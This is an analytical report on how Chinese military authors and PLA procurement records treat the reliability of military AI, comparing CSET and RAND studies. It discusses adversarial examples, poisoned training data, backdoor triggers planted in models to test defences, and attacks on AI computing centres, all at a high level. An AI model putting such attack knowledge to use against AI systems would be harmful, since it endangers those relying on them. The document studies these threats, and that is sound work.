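The earliest of the studies is Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (CSET, 2020). Most English-language work on the subject had relied on leaders' speeches and official plans, which a sceptic can dismiss as empty talk. Fedasiuk read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities to learn how they argued AI would affect military power and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first.

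People told Sam Bresnick that China was catching up with the United States in military AI, or had passed it, and that China cared less about the risks, but nobody could give him a source for either claim. He spent about six months reading to check, as he describes in McBrien, Bresnick and Patja's podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (2024), and wrote CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired a term for AI with one such as "weapon" or "deterrence", and found about 250. He kept 130 after reading the titles and abstracts, read those in full, and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI.

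PLA authors wrote only 20 of the 59 articles. Another 16 came from companies and research organisations in the defence industry, and 12 from academics at universities outside the PLA. Eight gave no affiliation, and the remaining three came from other companies or a ministry. The journals have closer military ties than the authors, since more than three quarters of the articles appeared in publications that the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies manage.

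Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed issues of 16 journals from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The journals included *Acta Armamentarii*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures*, and the team found them by starting with a few and following leads to others. They added journal articles by faculty of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, and ran keyword searches on state television and the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. In total, they collected more than 100 items, including journal articles, news and commentary. When a journal's full text wasn't online, they used abstracts or summaries.

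RAND describes the 16 journals as having PLA affiliations. Some belong to PLA bodies, but others are prominent AI or defence-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish, so an article in one of these may have no military author.

### Deception, intrusion and scarce data

The table compares the main concerns in each study.

| Concern | Fedasiuk, articles from 2016–2020 | Bresnick, articles from 2020–2022 | Wang and colleagues, items from January 2024 to July 2025 |
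|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples, camouflage, false targets | Fake signals, maps and videos |
| Intrusion and tampering | Cyber weaknesses in command systems | Contaminated training data, altered algorithms | Backdoors, attacks on computing centres |
| Data | Limited access | No recent combat data, poor sharing | Too little real-world data |
| Skills | Low technical literacy | Raised by authors, but outside the study's scope | Low AI literacy among commanders |
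| Testing and standards | Not a key finding | Both weak | Not a separate theme |
| Errors without an enemy | Miscalculation | Unexplainable, unpredictable or biased outputs | Hallucination, "information cocoons" |
| Escalation | A leading concern | A concern of most authors cited | Little discussion |

Authors in the earliest sample already worried that relying on AI would expose the PLA to deception by adversarial examples. The authors Bresnick read added that neural networks trained on too little data generalise badly, which makes them easier to disrupt. They also thought that camouflage and electro-optical false targets, dummies that look real to a camera or infrared sensor, could fool China's own sensors. By 2024 some authors had shifted their attention from the deception of sensors to the deception of commanders. Wang and colleagues cite an article whose authors expect an enemy to feed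 PLA systems fake signals, maps and videos, so that AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

The shortage of data is also a robustness problem. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and several authors Bresnick reviewed thought that military exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others doubted that a war would solve the problem, since confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battlefield data correctly.

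Wang and colleagues found the same shortage several years later and gave more detail on the fields it affects. Underwater work has limited sensors and lacks existing datasets, and engineers working on air combat have few real engagements to learn from. Researchers propose collecting more data, generating synthetic data and designing algorithms that learn from a handful of examples. Each of these has drawbacks for reliability. A recogniser trained on simulated dogfights may work well in simulation but fail in a real one, and nobody can measure the gap beforehand without the missing real data.

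The authors want more data but also fear tampering. Some of those Bresnick read pointed out that the more data a military holds, the harder it is to protect and the more chances an enemy has to alter it. PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the strongest militaries are vulnerable.

### The Army Research Institute's framework

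The RAND paper's passage on backdoors bears most directly on the PLA's confidence in its own AI. In it, Wang and colleagues report that scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. If the Army were rating its systems this way, that would be strong evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

The article they cite supports a narrower claim. It appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Intelligent Science and Technology* in September 2024, and its title describes research on methods and an architecture for evaluating defences against AI backdoors. Researchers can develop such a method in a laboratory, without using a fielded system, by planting triggers in models and checking whether a defence removes them. Wang and colleagues name no system that the Army has rated and give no scores. The article is reasonable evidence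 that Army researchers study how to test defences, which the publication counts could not establish.

Going by their titles, the other two journal articles in the RAND passage are about using AI to protect computers. One seems to use deep learning to analyse the behaviour of users and devices on a network, and the other seems to survey deep learning for detecting malicious code. A reader who takes the passage as a list of research on attacks against AI will overestimate how much of it there is.

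Wang and colleagues also cite a May 2025 article in the PLA Daily by Kang and Li, two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University, with a headline about "anti-artificial intelligence operations". Kang and Li wrote that an enemy might attack the computing centres and power plants that military AI depends on. Such an article can serve both as a warning about Chinese systems and as advice on where to attack American ones.

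### Trust and testing

Bresnick's findings on testing help fill a gap left by ETO's and ASPI's totals. The Chinese military authors he studied agreed that testing is essential if soldiers are to trust intelligent systems, but they thought it was going badly. They argued that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. They also saw no settled way to measure a system's intelligence and no adequate standards for engineers to test against.

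Their proposals show that they thought the work was at an early stage. Some wanted standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles, and others wanted dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Several argued that every supplier should test its own component before anyone connects the parts, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm. They envisioned trials and simulation rather than mathematical proof that a system stays within its limits. Bresnick counts poor standards and testing among the most serious threats to the PLA's plans.

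Adversarial examples take up little space in his account of distrust. He gives 20 examples of concerns about whether AI systems are trustworthy. Eight are about explainability, the ability to see why a system gave its answer, and four are about predictability. Only two are about robustness or security, and one of those concerns adversarial examples. He chose these as illustrations, so the proportions are only suggestive, but they fit the rest of his report. The typical author was less worried about an enemy using adversarial examples than about AI systems whose reasoning a commander cannot follow.

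Wang and colleagues studied kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and logistics. They do not treat testing as a separate topic, though they mention a proposed platform for sharing equipment test data. It is therefore unknown whether PLA authors still complained about testing in 2024.

### What changed after 2022

Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false, appears only in the RAND sample. So does the "information cocoon", in which an officer sees only the explanations his AI system offers and stops looking for others. Some scholars also worry that AI will make mistakes no human would make, and that users will overlook these mistakes because they cannot imagine them.

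These concerns almost certainly arrived with chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, just before Bresnick's period ended, and none of the three samples covers 2023. Much of the apparent change in what worries the PLA is a change in what people mean by AI, from the image recognisers an author probably had in mind in 2019 to the language models an author writing about planning software has in mind in 2025.

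The complaint about skills is older. Fedasiuk reported that service members' limited technical literacy held back the use of AI. Authors in the RAND sample want unified courses, libraries of teaching cases and secondments to national construction projects where officers can practise working with machines. The authors Bresnick studied also raised workforce problems, but he left these out of his analysis, so a comparison of the three reports would wrongly suggest that the concern disappeared in 2020 and returned in 2024.

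### Disagreement over escalation

Fedasiuk's experts most often argued that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried in particular that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences or shorten the time China has to respond to an attack. Bresnick reports that most of the scholars he cites thought emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, and that some feared humans might lose control of AI systems. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in the PLA literature.

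The search terms suggest that Bresnick and RAND got different results because they looked at different kinds of articles, rather than because the PLA stopped worrying about AI at some point after 2022. Six of Bresnick's seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and an article that contains such a pair is very likely to discuss how wars start. RAND's 16 journals are mostly about engineering, and there is no reason for a paper on planning the flight paths of a drone swarm to mention nuclear crises.

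Chinese writing on escalation continued in journals that RAND did not cover. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reviews Chinese analysts who argue that AI shortens the time for decisions, produces wrong assessments from thin or biased data, and is open to cyber manipulation. They add that because AI is a "black box," neither side can predict what the other's systems will do. His sources include an article on American military AI and strategic stability, published in spring 2025 in the international relations journal *Global Review*. RAND's study covered that period but not that journal.

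Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate these risks or be interested in them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists. Yuan's sources provide some evidence that civilians do much of this work, but it is not conclusive, because he also cites a 2021 PLA Daily article that calls AI a key variable for global strategic stability.

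RAND's sample includes an exception. NUDT researchers warned in the PLA Daily in September 2024 that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention, but they were writing about intervention by a "hegemonic country", plainly the United States. Authors may find it easier to write about escalation when another country causes it. If so, a search for worry about China's own systems would miss much of what they think about the danger in general.

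### Why no one can calculate a share

Bresnick counted 59 of the 130 Chinese defence authors in his sample, or 45 percent, as seeing obstacles to military AI. That share applies only to his sample, which depended on the keywords he chose. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning reasonably that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. An author who called for better sensors was therefore counted as thinking the existing ones were poor. This rule probably captured some real concerns that authors had to disguise, along with some ordinary advice from authors who saw no problem.

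Researchers can't use journals to calculate what share of the PLA holds a given view, because they have neither a list of the people whose opinions matter nor a known chance of hearing from each. Officers who are content with their equipment may never write about it, and those who run the most sensitive programmes are probably not allowed to. Bresnick says in McBrien and colleagues' podcast that the influence of the authors he studied is "completely unclear", as is how much they know about the PLA's latest work. He thinks the journals are probably less censored than the mass media, because academics are writing for one another, but nobody can tell how much the authors censor themselves.

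Snowballing has a similar problem, since the journals it finds depend on where the search began. Wang and colleagues defend their list by arguing that its research matches the PLA's stated aim of using AI to speed up kill chains. This argument is close to circular, because a list of journals that left out every dissenting view would also match official policy. They also could not tell which articles mattered most, because the articles were too recent to have many citations.

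They acknowledge a larger limit, that findings in academic journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice. To check, they also looked at news reports. Many units reported using AI to manage supplies and warehouses. But for faster decisions and cooperating machines, which are common topics in the journals, they found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications and no evidence of concrete use. News has the opposite bias, since propaganda tends to leave out weaknesses, so neither kind of source can be used to correct the other.

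Close reading can still show that a concern exists in the Chinese defence community and why people hold it. Three researchers or teams, working with different samples, each found authors who publicly doubted that military AI would withstand deception. These findings refute the claim Bresnick set out to check, that the Chinese don't care about the risks, if that claim is meant to cover everyone.

### Candour or a request for money

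The PLA has a long tradition of criticising itself in print. Blasko's *The "Two Incompatibles" and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability* (2013) disputed a foreign attaché's remark that the PLA was far less effective than it believed, and pointed to a large body of official writing about its shortcomings. The "two incompatibles" is one of several stock phrases for these shortcomings. Another is the "five incapables", a list of things officers often struggle to do, such as judging a situation independently. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes a more recent PLA Daily essay that combined the usual praise for modernisation with criticism of "profound deficiencies" in joint operations.

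Blasko treats such criticism as an honest assessment. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), he argues that senior civilian and military leaders recognise significant shortcomings in how the PLA fights and commands. In testimony to a US congressional commission that year, he added that the criticism appears amid "glowing prose", that units probably study it in compulsory political training, and that bad news seldom appears in China's English-language publications. The criticism is therefore unlikely to be meant only to impress foreigners. But a text that every unit routinely studies is also weak evidence of alarm, because the genre requires the author to find some fault.

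Authors may instead describe a weakness to get money to fix it. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts frequently cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment. They also tended to exaggerate the gap, sometimes by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. He compares this with American talk of a "missile gap" during the Cold War.

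In Bresnick's sample, the vice chairman of an alliance of Chinese sensor companies wrote that domestic sensors lag well behind the best foreign ones, and that the state should therefore fund companies that develop materials for better ones. He may well be right about the sensors, but he had an incentive to stress the gap because his alliance's members would receive the money. Engineers who write technical papers have a milder version of the same incentive. An engineer with a new method for recognising targets from a few radar images has to begin by explaining that radar images are scarce.

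The search for funds may not explain most of the criticism, because some complaints aren't about problems that more money for the writers' own institutions would obviously solve. The officers at the Dalian Naval Academy who wrote about paper records were describing poor record-keeping in their own service. At least one expert urged caution about using AI for military purposes at all, which is unlikely to win a larger AI budget. Complaints about testing are harder to classify, because a test site costs money but strict testing also delays the projects that depend on it.

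The two motives can coexist, since a real weakness makes the best case for a grant. It is harder to tell whether a complaint is specific to China, which matters to anyone studying the PLA's confidence. Neural networks are hard to explain and vulnerable to adversarial examples in every country, and a Chinese author can learn this from American papers without knowing anything about Chinese weapons. Bresnick separates such general problems from those specific to China, which are mostly about data, sensors, standards and testing. Adversarial examples are a general problem, so worrying about them shows that PLA authors know the literature but reveals very little about how the AI in their own missiles behaves.

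Dong, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises a different possibility, that foreign reports of Chinese weakness may calm fears of a "China threat". China might welcome this effect, but it is unlikely to be why the articles were written. They are in Chinese, written for other Chinese specialists, and published in journals that Bresnick found hard to locate online without a CNKI subscription.

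The doubts did not stop the PLA from adopting AI. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a notice of an essay that Bresnick and two colleagues published in *Foreign Affairs* that March, describes a rapid push to build AI into the Chinese military. The PLA may have solved some of the problems raised from 2020 to 2022, or decided to accept them. Purchase records are a better source than more articles for finding out which.

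Researchers could also test the funding explanation fairly directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could record who funded the articles and journals they reviewed. Many Chinese journal articles list their grants, so researchers could check whether the authors who call a field backward have projects in it, and whether authors without such projects describe it in the same terms.

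## Procurement notices and patents as a check on publications

The PLA buys much of what its researchers write about, including software that recognises targets, detects camouflaged objects and identifies faked video. Military authors also complain that China tests its AI poorly, but purchases that would fix this are hard to find in public records, perhaps partly because nobody has looked for them systematically. None of CSET's three studies of Chinese military procurement gives a figure for testing, robustness or attacks on AI, so any comparison with the journals has to rely on individual examples.

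### What a purchase record contains

When the PLA buys something openly, it publishes a request for proposal that describes the product and invites bids. After choosing a supplier, it publishes an award notice with the winner's name and usually the price. An award is stronger evidence of intent than a journal article because the military has committed money. Requests often set specific requirements. For example, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes requests for cameras that can identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97 percent accuracy. A paper reporting the same figure would not show that a military buyer had asked for it.

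Buyers are harder to identify from these records. Officials often replace details in project titles with "XX" or 某 ("a certain"). *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, cites an April 2025 notice whose issuer could be either a PLA body or a defence company. Award notices are therefore better evidence of who sells AI to the Chinese military than of which unit will use it.

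A patent application names the applicant and describes a method and the problem it addresses. It doesn't show that anyone has built or bought the invention.

### CSET's three studies

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. According to CSET's *IBM Watson leaves China in defeat*, the researchers sorted the contracts by hand into seven types of use and checked their work with an AI research assistant. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will break down), information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

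According to CSET's summary of the study, AI made up about 1.9 percent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. The summary has no figure for testing or robustness, but CSET posted the raw data on GitHub, so an outsider could read all 343 contracts in a day or two.

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They first searched for notices containing a term from a list of Chinese AI keywords. They then checked the project titles against longer lists of AI and non-AI terms, and separately had a language model judge each notice against a written definition. If the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

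The definition covers anything that may involve developing or using AI, including data collection and hardware such as autonomous vehicles. McFaul and colleagues explicitly include testing and evaluation technologies, but they don't count them separately because they study the suppliers.

The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the brief gives the increase as 16 percent. The value of the contracts rose 12.5 percent. The full years can't be compared because of a gap in the records for early 2023.

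Probasco and colleagues read requests instead of awards. Their dataset has more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, which they did not count by technique or military task. Some requests were too vague to classify and others involved several techniques, so they thought a count could mislead. They also left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later studies. Requests to test AI on drones would probably fall into that group.

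| Study | Documents | Period | AI-related documents | Testing or robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Contracts | 2020 | 343 | No figure in CSET's summary |
| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices | 2023–2024 | 2,857 | Within scope, no separate count |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposal | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 | No counts by technique or task |

The rise from 343 to 2,857 can't be read as a growth rate because the two studies used different methods and covered periods of different lengths. The table also doesn't show that the PLA fulfilled about a third of its requests, because a single purchase can appear twice among the requests, first as a notice of intent and later as an open tender. The awards also include sole-source purchases, which involve no competition.

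The spending figures are just as hard to compare. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The award notices from 2023 and 2024 add up to $535.5 million over two years, and about a quarter of them give no price. If the unpriced contracts were worth as much on average as the others, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. This doesn't mean that spending fell, because the later figure is based only on published prices, whereas the earlier estimate presumably allows for purchases outside the sample.

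### Four contracts for testing and verification

McFaul and colleagues describe about 25 contracts individually, and four of them seem to involve testing or verification:

- Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a module that analyses uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, and for an environment in which to verify it.
- A drone maker owned by the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won one for a set of indicators to verify the performance of a detection payload on the Rainbow-4 drone.
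- Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The average contract for a research institution was about $161,000.
- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, with the words "AI Adversarial" in its title.

The Beijing Jiaotong contract is the clearest case of robustness work, and McFaul and colleagues think it was probably meant for assessing the robustness of certain systems. The Rainbow-4 contract is closer to equipment that soldiers might use, because the Rainbow series is a line of combat drones. But it is unclear from its title whether the tests concern the AI that interprets the images or only the sensor's range and sharpness.

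The other two are harder to interpret. "Verification" in the Northwestern Polytechnical title could mean anything from a formal check of the algorithm's behaviour to a demonstration that it runs. The Tsinghua title uses 对抗, which is as ambiguous here as it is in military papers. McFaul and colleagues suggest that the software could help to stress-test drones' targeting. It could equally provide simulated opponents for practice combat, which would have little to do with adversarial examples.

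Four of the 2,857 contracts are known to be for testing, so the share is at least 0.14 percent. Those four make up 16 percent of the 25 contracts that McFaul and colleagues picked as examples of military uses and notable suppliers. Because the 25 are not a random sample, the share of testing contracts among all 2,857 could be anywhere in a wide range.

The keyword lists alone would not give a better estimate. They include "adversarial training", "malicious sample" and "explainability", but not the usual Chinese terms for robustness (鲁棒性) or adversarial examples (对抗样本). This probably excluded few relevant notices, since one about testing an image recogniser would almost certainly mention target recognition or an algorithm. The term 安全系统 may have excluded more. It is on the list of words that mark a title as unrelated to AI, and CSET translates it as "safety system", but it can also mean "security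 system". It was presumably included to remove notices about things like alarms, but a project to secure an AI model could have a similar title. A person would then have looked at the notice only if the language model classified it as AI.

Someone with access to the 2,857 titles could do the missing count in about eight hours, at ten seconds a title. The masked titles would remain unclear, but the count would still be much better than an estimate from four examples.

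### Requests about deception

Most of the robustness-related requests in Probasco and colleagues' study concern deception by an enemy or intruder. The PLA asked for software to recognise camouflaged people, remove background clutter from sensor readings and help missiles tell targets from clutter. It also asked for algorithms to counter jamming, and for face recognition with "anti-spoofing features" and checks that the face in front of the camera belongs to a living person. These requests are closer to the older PLA research on noise, clutter and decoys than to the literature on adversarial examples.

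In one request, the PLA asked for four models for detecting deepfakes (images, video or audio faked with AI) and three benchmark datasets, which are sets of examples with known answers used to measure how often a detector is right. This is the clearest request for evaluation material that Probasco and colleagues describe, and it suggests that at least one buyer wanted to measure the detectors instead of trusting the supplier.

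Other requests use the vocabulary of AI security but are about different problems. One is for a tool to detect "cyber backdoors", meaning hidden ways into a computer network rather than backdoors in AI models. The PLA also asked for AI that stress-tests encryption, and for tests of whether encryption can withstand quantum computers. A keyword search for "backdoor" or "testing" would return all of these.

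Probasco and colleagues give no example of a request to protect the PLA's own models from adversarial examples or poisoned training data. This is only weak evidence that the PLA isn't buying such protection, because the study covers command, surveillance, communications and related tasks, and describes a small selection of the requests in its dataset.

The deadlines may matter more for reliability than any single request. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, usually on a small budget. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out prototypes to learn what works. If so, the purchases are themselves a kind of test, but a few months leaves little time to try a system in different weather, against different equipment and against people trying to fool it.

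### Warnings and purchases of generative AI

Generative AI offers the best chance to compare what PLA researchers write with what the military buys, because both kinds of evidence cover the same few years. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy and two civilian universities wrote that language models hallucinate too much for direct use in open-source intelligence (intelligence from public information). But they were also presenting their own specialised model for that work, built on Meta's Llama, so the weakness they described was partly an argument for their product.

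Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three likely described purchases, or attempted purchases, for intelligence work. Another fifteen plausibly did, but the documents contained too little detail to confirm this.

One of the three notices is directly about reliability. In August 2024 an institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation published a tender for tools to support a model that traces its answers to sources, including one for people to score, sort and evaluate the answers as they came in. The tender closely matches a recommendation that military researchers at the Academy had made in an article nine months earlier, to develop technology that traces AI-generated content to its sources and checks its reliability. The buyer belongs to a defence conglomerate, not the PLA, and there is no evidence that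 it acted on the article.

In September 2024 DataExa, a company that sells intelligence software to the PLA, applied to patent a training method that it said would make a military language model less likely to hallucinate. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. The patent is better evidence that DataExa expected military customers to care about hallucination than that the company had solved the problem.

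The PLA bought quickly despite the warnings. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. By late May Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents, some of which contained several. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also conclude from procurement documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek. They report a continuing debate over its usefulness. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary of their article, some powerful institutions support using it and others remain sceptical.

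Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an October 2025 article, reprinted in the Taipei Times. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek. Two dozen tenders and patents were about drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, or whether the PLA had fulfilled a tender for robot dogs that search for threats.

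The article also reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not verify the claim, which covers the system's speed but not its accuracy. None of these reviews counted patents for protecting AI models against attack or for testing them.

### What public records leave out

Public procurement records omit classified purchases, which probably include much of the PLA's most sensitive AI. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in their dataset, so tests of how well a missile's seeker resists decoys would be missing even if the PLA ran many of them. McFaul and colleagues note that winning an open bid can also give a company access to non-public or sole-source contracts, so work that follows from a public contract may not appear in the records.

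Work that the military does in-house may leave no purchase record. The PLA Army Research Institute, for example, published an article on testing defences against backdoors. It could do that work with its own staff and computers, so the work would appear in a journal but not necessarily in a tender. This gap probably matters more for testing than for most subjects, because a military has good reason not to show an outside company where its systems fail.

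Testing may also be hidden inside larger contracts. If a supplier has to show that a camera reaches 97 percent accuracy before the PLA accepts it, the project title will mention only the camera. A count of contracts with "testing" in the title would miss this and understate how much testing the PLA pays for.

The newer studies are harder for outsiders to check than the one from 2021. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online, and the brief cites no individual documents because they are sensitive. Haver's procurement records are in Recorded Future's own files.

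### Where purchases and papers agree

Publications and procurement notices agree most closely on the need for data. RAND found that PLA authors complained of a lack of data, particularly for underwater work. Probasco and colleagues found requests for projects to measure ocean noise, salinity and temperature, and for the storage and computing power to handle the results. A sonar recogniser needs these measurements to distinguish a submarine from the normal background, so the projects address a cause of unreliable AI even though none of the requests refers to robustness.

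Procurement notices are also consistent with publications on false information. PLA authors expect an enemy to feed their systems fake signals and videos, and the PLA is requesting tools to detect fakes. It is also requesting tools to make them, so the notices do not show that fear of deception is the main motive.

Procurement notices and publications differ most clearly on testing. The Chinese authors in CSET's 2024 study complain about testing, but only a handful of the purchases that CSET describes are for testing AI. None of the published examples involve explainability, which those authors raised more often than attacks. Much of this gap could be due to in-house work, but the military could also be leaving testing to suppliers or postponing the expense. The notices alone cannot separate these explanations.

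Adversarial machine learning shows a similar gap between publications and procurement. Chinese researchers have published many papers on it, but McFaul and colleagues describe only one contract with "adversarial" in its title, and that contract may be about simulated combat. Researchers at civilian universities have academic reasons to study attacks whether or not the PLA pays for the work.

Institutions also rank differently by contracts than by publications. None of the Seven Sons is in ETO's top ten for adversarial machine learning, but together they won 114 AI-related contracts, and three of them were among the 15 largest suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, while Tsinghua, second on ETO's list, won seven. The Chinese Academy of Sciences tops ETO's list and, with 92 contracts, was also the leading research institution in the award notices. An English-language publication ranking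 is therefore a poor guide to which universities supply the PLA, although the contracts cover all kinds of AI and so do not show that the Seven Sons do more work on robustness.

Publication counts have a larger gap in their coverage of companies. Among suppliers with at least two contracts, firms that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, and most are small. A company that sells drone software has little reason to publish papers on how it tests the product, so much of the testing of the PLA's commercial AI could be missing from both journals and contract titles.

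## What publication data can show about PLA priorities and confidence

Openly published papers are good evidence of which AI subjects Chinese military researchers work on. They are weaker evidence of what the PLA considers urgent, and almost no evidence of whether a commander trusts the target recogniser in a particular missile. A sharp rise in robustness papers would be very weak evidence that the PLA distrusts its AI, because other causes could easily produce the same rise.

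### The case for reading priorities from papers

Murdick and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the security forces' open AI research was "consistent with higher level doctrine and activities", and that it could therefore help outsiders understand Chinese military priorities. They matched groups of papers to the forces' activities. For example, the Rocket Force publishes on helping missile seekers recognise targets, and in 2020 it launched a $1.1 million competition for university teams to develop image recognition that works in cluttered scenes. A research centre of the Ministry of Public Security sponsored two of the ministry's AI papers, and in 2017 it unveiled a system for airports in Nanjing and Chengdu that combines video feeds with passengers' social media profiles. Authors from the People's Armed Police wrote 49 papers in two clusters on steganography, which hides a message inside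 an ordinary-looking image, and in 2015 the force filed a patent on detecting it.

These matches make it unlikely that the forces publish mainly to mislead foreigners. But most are unsurprising, since a police force that publishes on tracking people will nearly always have a system for tracking people. Murdick and colleagues chose one or two clusters per force to illustrate their method. They did not count the clusters that matched no known programme or the programmes that had no papers. Some of their outside evidence also came from the researchers themselves. The steganography patent and five later awards from a student competition went to the People's Armed Police's engineering university.

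A harder test would be to identify the fastest-growing subjects in papers up to 2015 and check which appeared in contracts and exercises by 2020. Nobody seems to have done this for the PLA. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed it as future work, asking how often ideas in PLA journals reach deployment and whether the journals reliably give early warning of new capabilities.

The 2021 argument is therefore fairly strong for broad subjects such as missile guidance or face recognition. It does not extend to confidence, because a military would publish on missile seekers whether it was confident in its own or worried about them.

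### Secret work

Murdick and colleagues acknowledge that each force has an unknown mix of open and undisclosed projects, and they think authors probably avoid discussing specific applications in public. This skews the open papers towards general methods. An engineer may be able to publish a better way of finding ships in public satellite images, but is very unlikely to publish how often a missile in service picks the wrong ship. The error rate would be far more useful than the method for judging the PLA's confidence.

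Publication counts can hide growth in PLA research if the share kept secret changes. If that share stays the same, the number of open papers will rise and fall with the total. But suppose the PLA does 1,000 studies on robustness in a year and keeps half of them secret, so that 500 appear. If it later does 1,250 and keeps 60 percent secret, 500 will still appear, and an outside analyst will see no growth.

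The hidden share has probably risen recently. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes rules from February 2025 that restrict what people in China may publish online about the military. The banned subjects include undisclosed information on weapons development and testing. *China Military Science*, one of the two most authoritative journals of the Academy of Military Sciences, appears to have stopped offering its issues to the public. The Air Force and Navy newspapers became unavailable to the public several years earlier.

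Morris sees early signs of a chill but says that people are still assessing the effects. The rules are about online information, and he does not say how far they apply to engineering journals. Wang and colleagues' sample could help to show this, because it covers 13 months before the rules came out and about six months after. If articles on testing became rarer in the later period while articles on algorithms did not, the rules would be a likely cause. Until someone checks, a fall in military papers on AI testing since early 2025 would be very hard to interpret.

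### Rewards for publishing

Chinese researchers have had strong reasons to publish even when no one needs the results. Many universities used to pay bonuses for papers in indexed international journals, and promotion has often depended on the number of papers. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* links China's rise in science to almost a decade of generous funding and policies meant to increase academic output. Such policies could increase the number of robustness papers even if interest in robustness stayed the same.

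Analysts usually correct for publication rewards by measuring robustness papers as a share of all AI papers. If rewards raise an institute's AI output from 1,000 papers to 1,500, and its robustness papers from 50 to 75, the share stays at 5 percent and the analyst correctly sees no change in emphasis. This works only if rewards raise output equally across subjects, and they may not. A student can test a new adversarial attack on public images with one graphics card, while a paper on sonar may require a ship. Authors who need a paper quickly would then favour adversarial examples, and the share would rise for reasons unrelated to military priorities.

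Rewards for publishing are a poor explanation for the growth in the security forces' AI papers before 2020, because the forces' total paper output was falling at the same time and a general push to publish should have raised both. Such rewards could still explain why an author who had already chosen AI picked an easy subject within it.

### Access to Chinese journals

In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a security review of CNKI, partly because the database held sensitive information on important scientific achievements. In March 2023, according to Ithaka S+R, users outside China lost access to CNKI's collections of theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data. CSET's 2024 study of obstacles to military AI uses a copy of CNKI records from 30 March 2023.

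Outside research may have helped cause the restrictions. CSET says the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET's own, had alarmed Beijing. If so, the authorities know that foreigners read these papers, and anyone who approves a military article for publication may now consider that.

The suspension did not affect the journal collection, which Murdick and colleagues had used, so the loss was smaller than it first seemed. Access to the other collections returned in the spring of 2024, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) lists doctoral dissertations and conference proceedings among the restored material. A patient reader with a subscription can therefore do most of what was possible in 2021.

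Two problems remain. First, CDL reports that CNKI has temporarily removed some journal articles to check their copyright, and that users cannot find or download them. Second, a subscription lets someone read articles one by one but does not put millions of records into a database such as ETO's.

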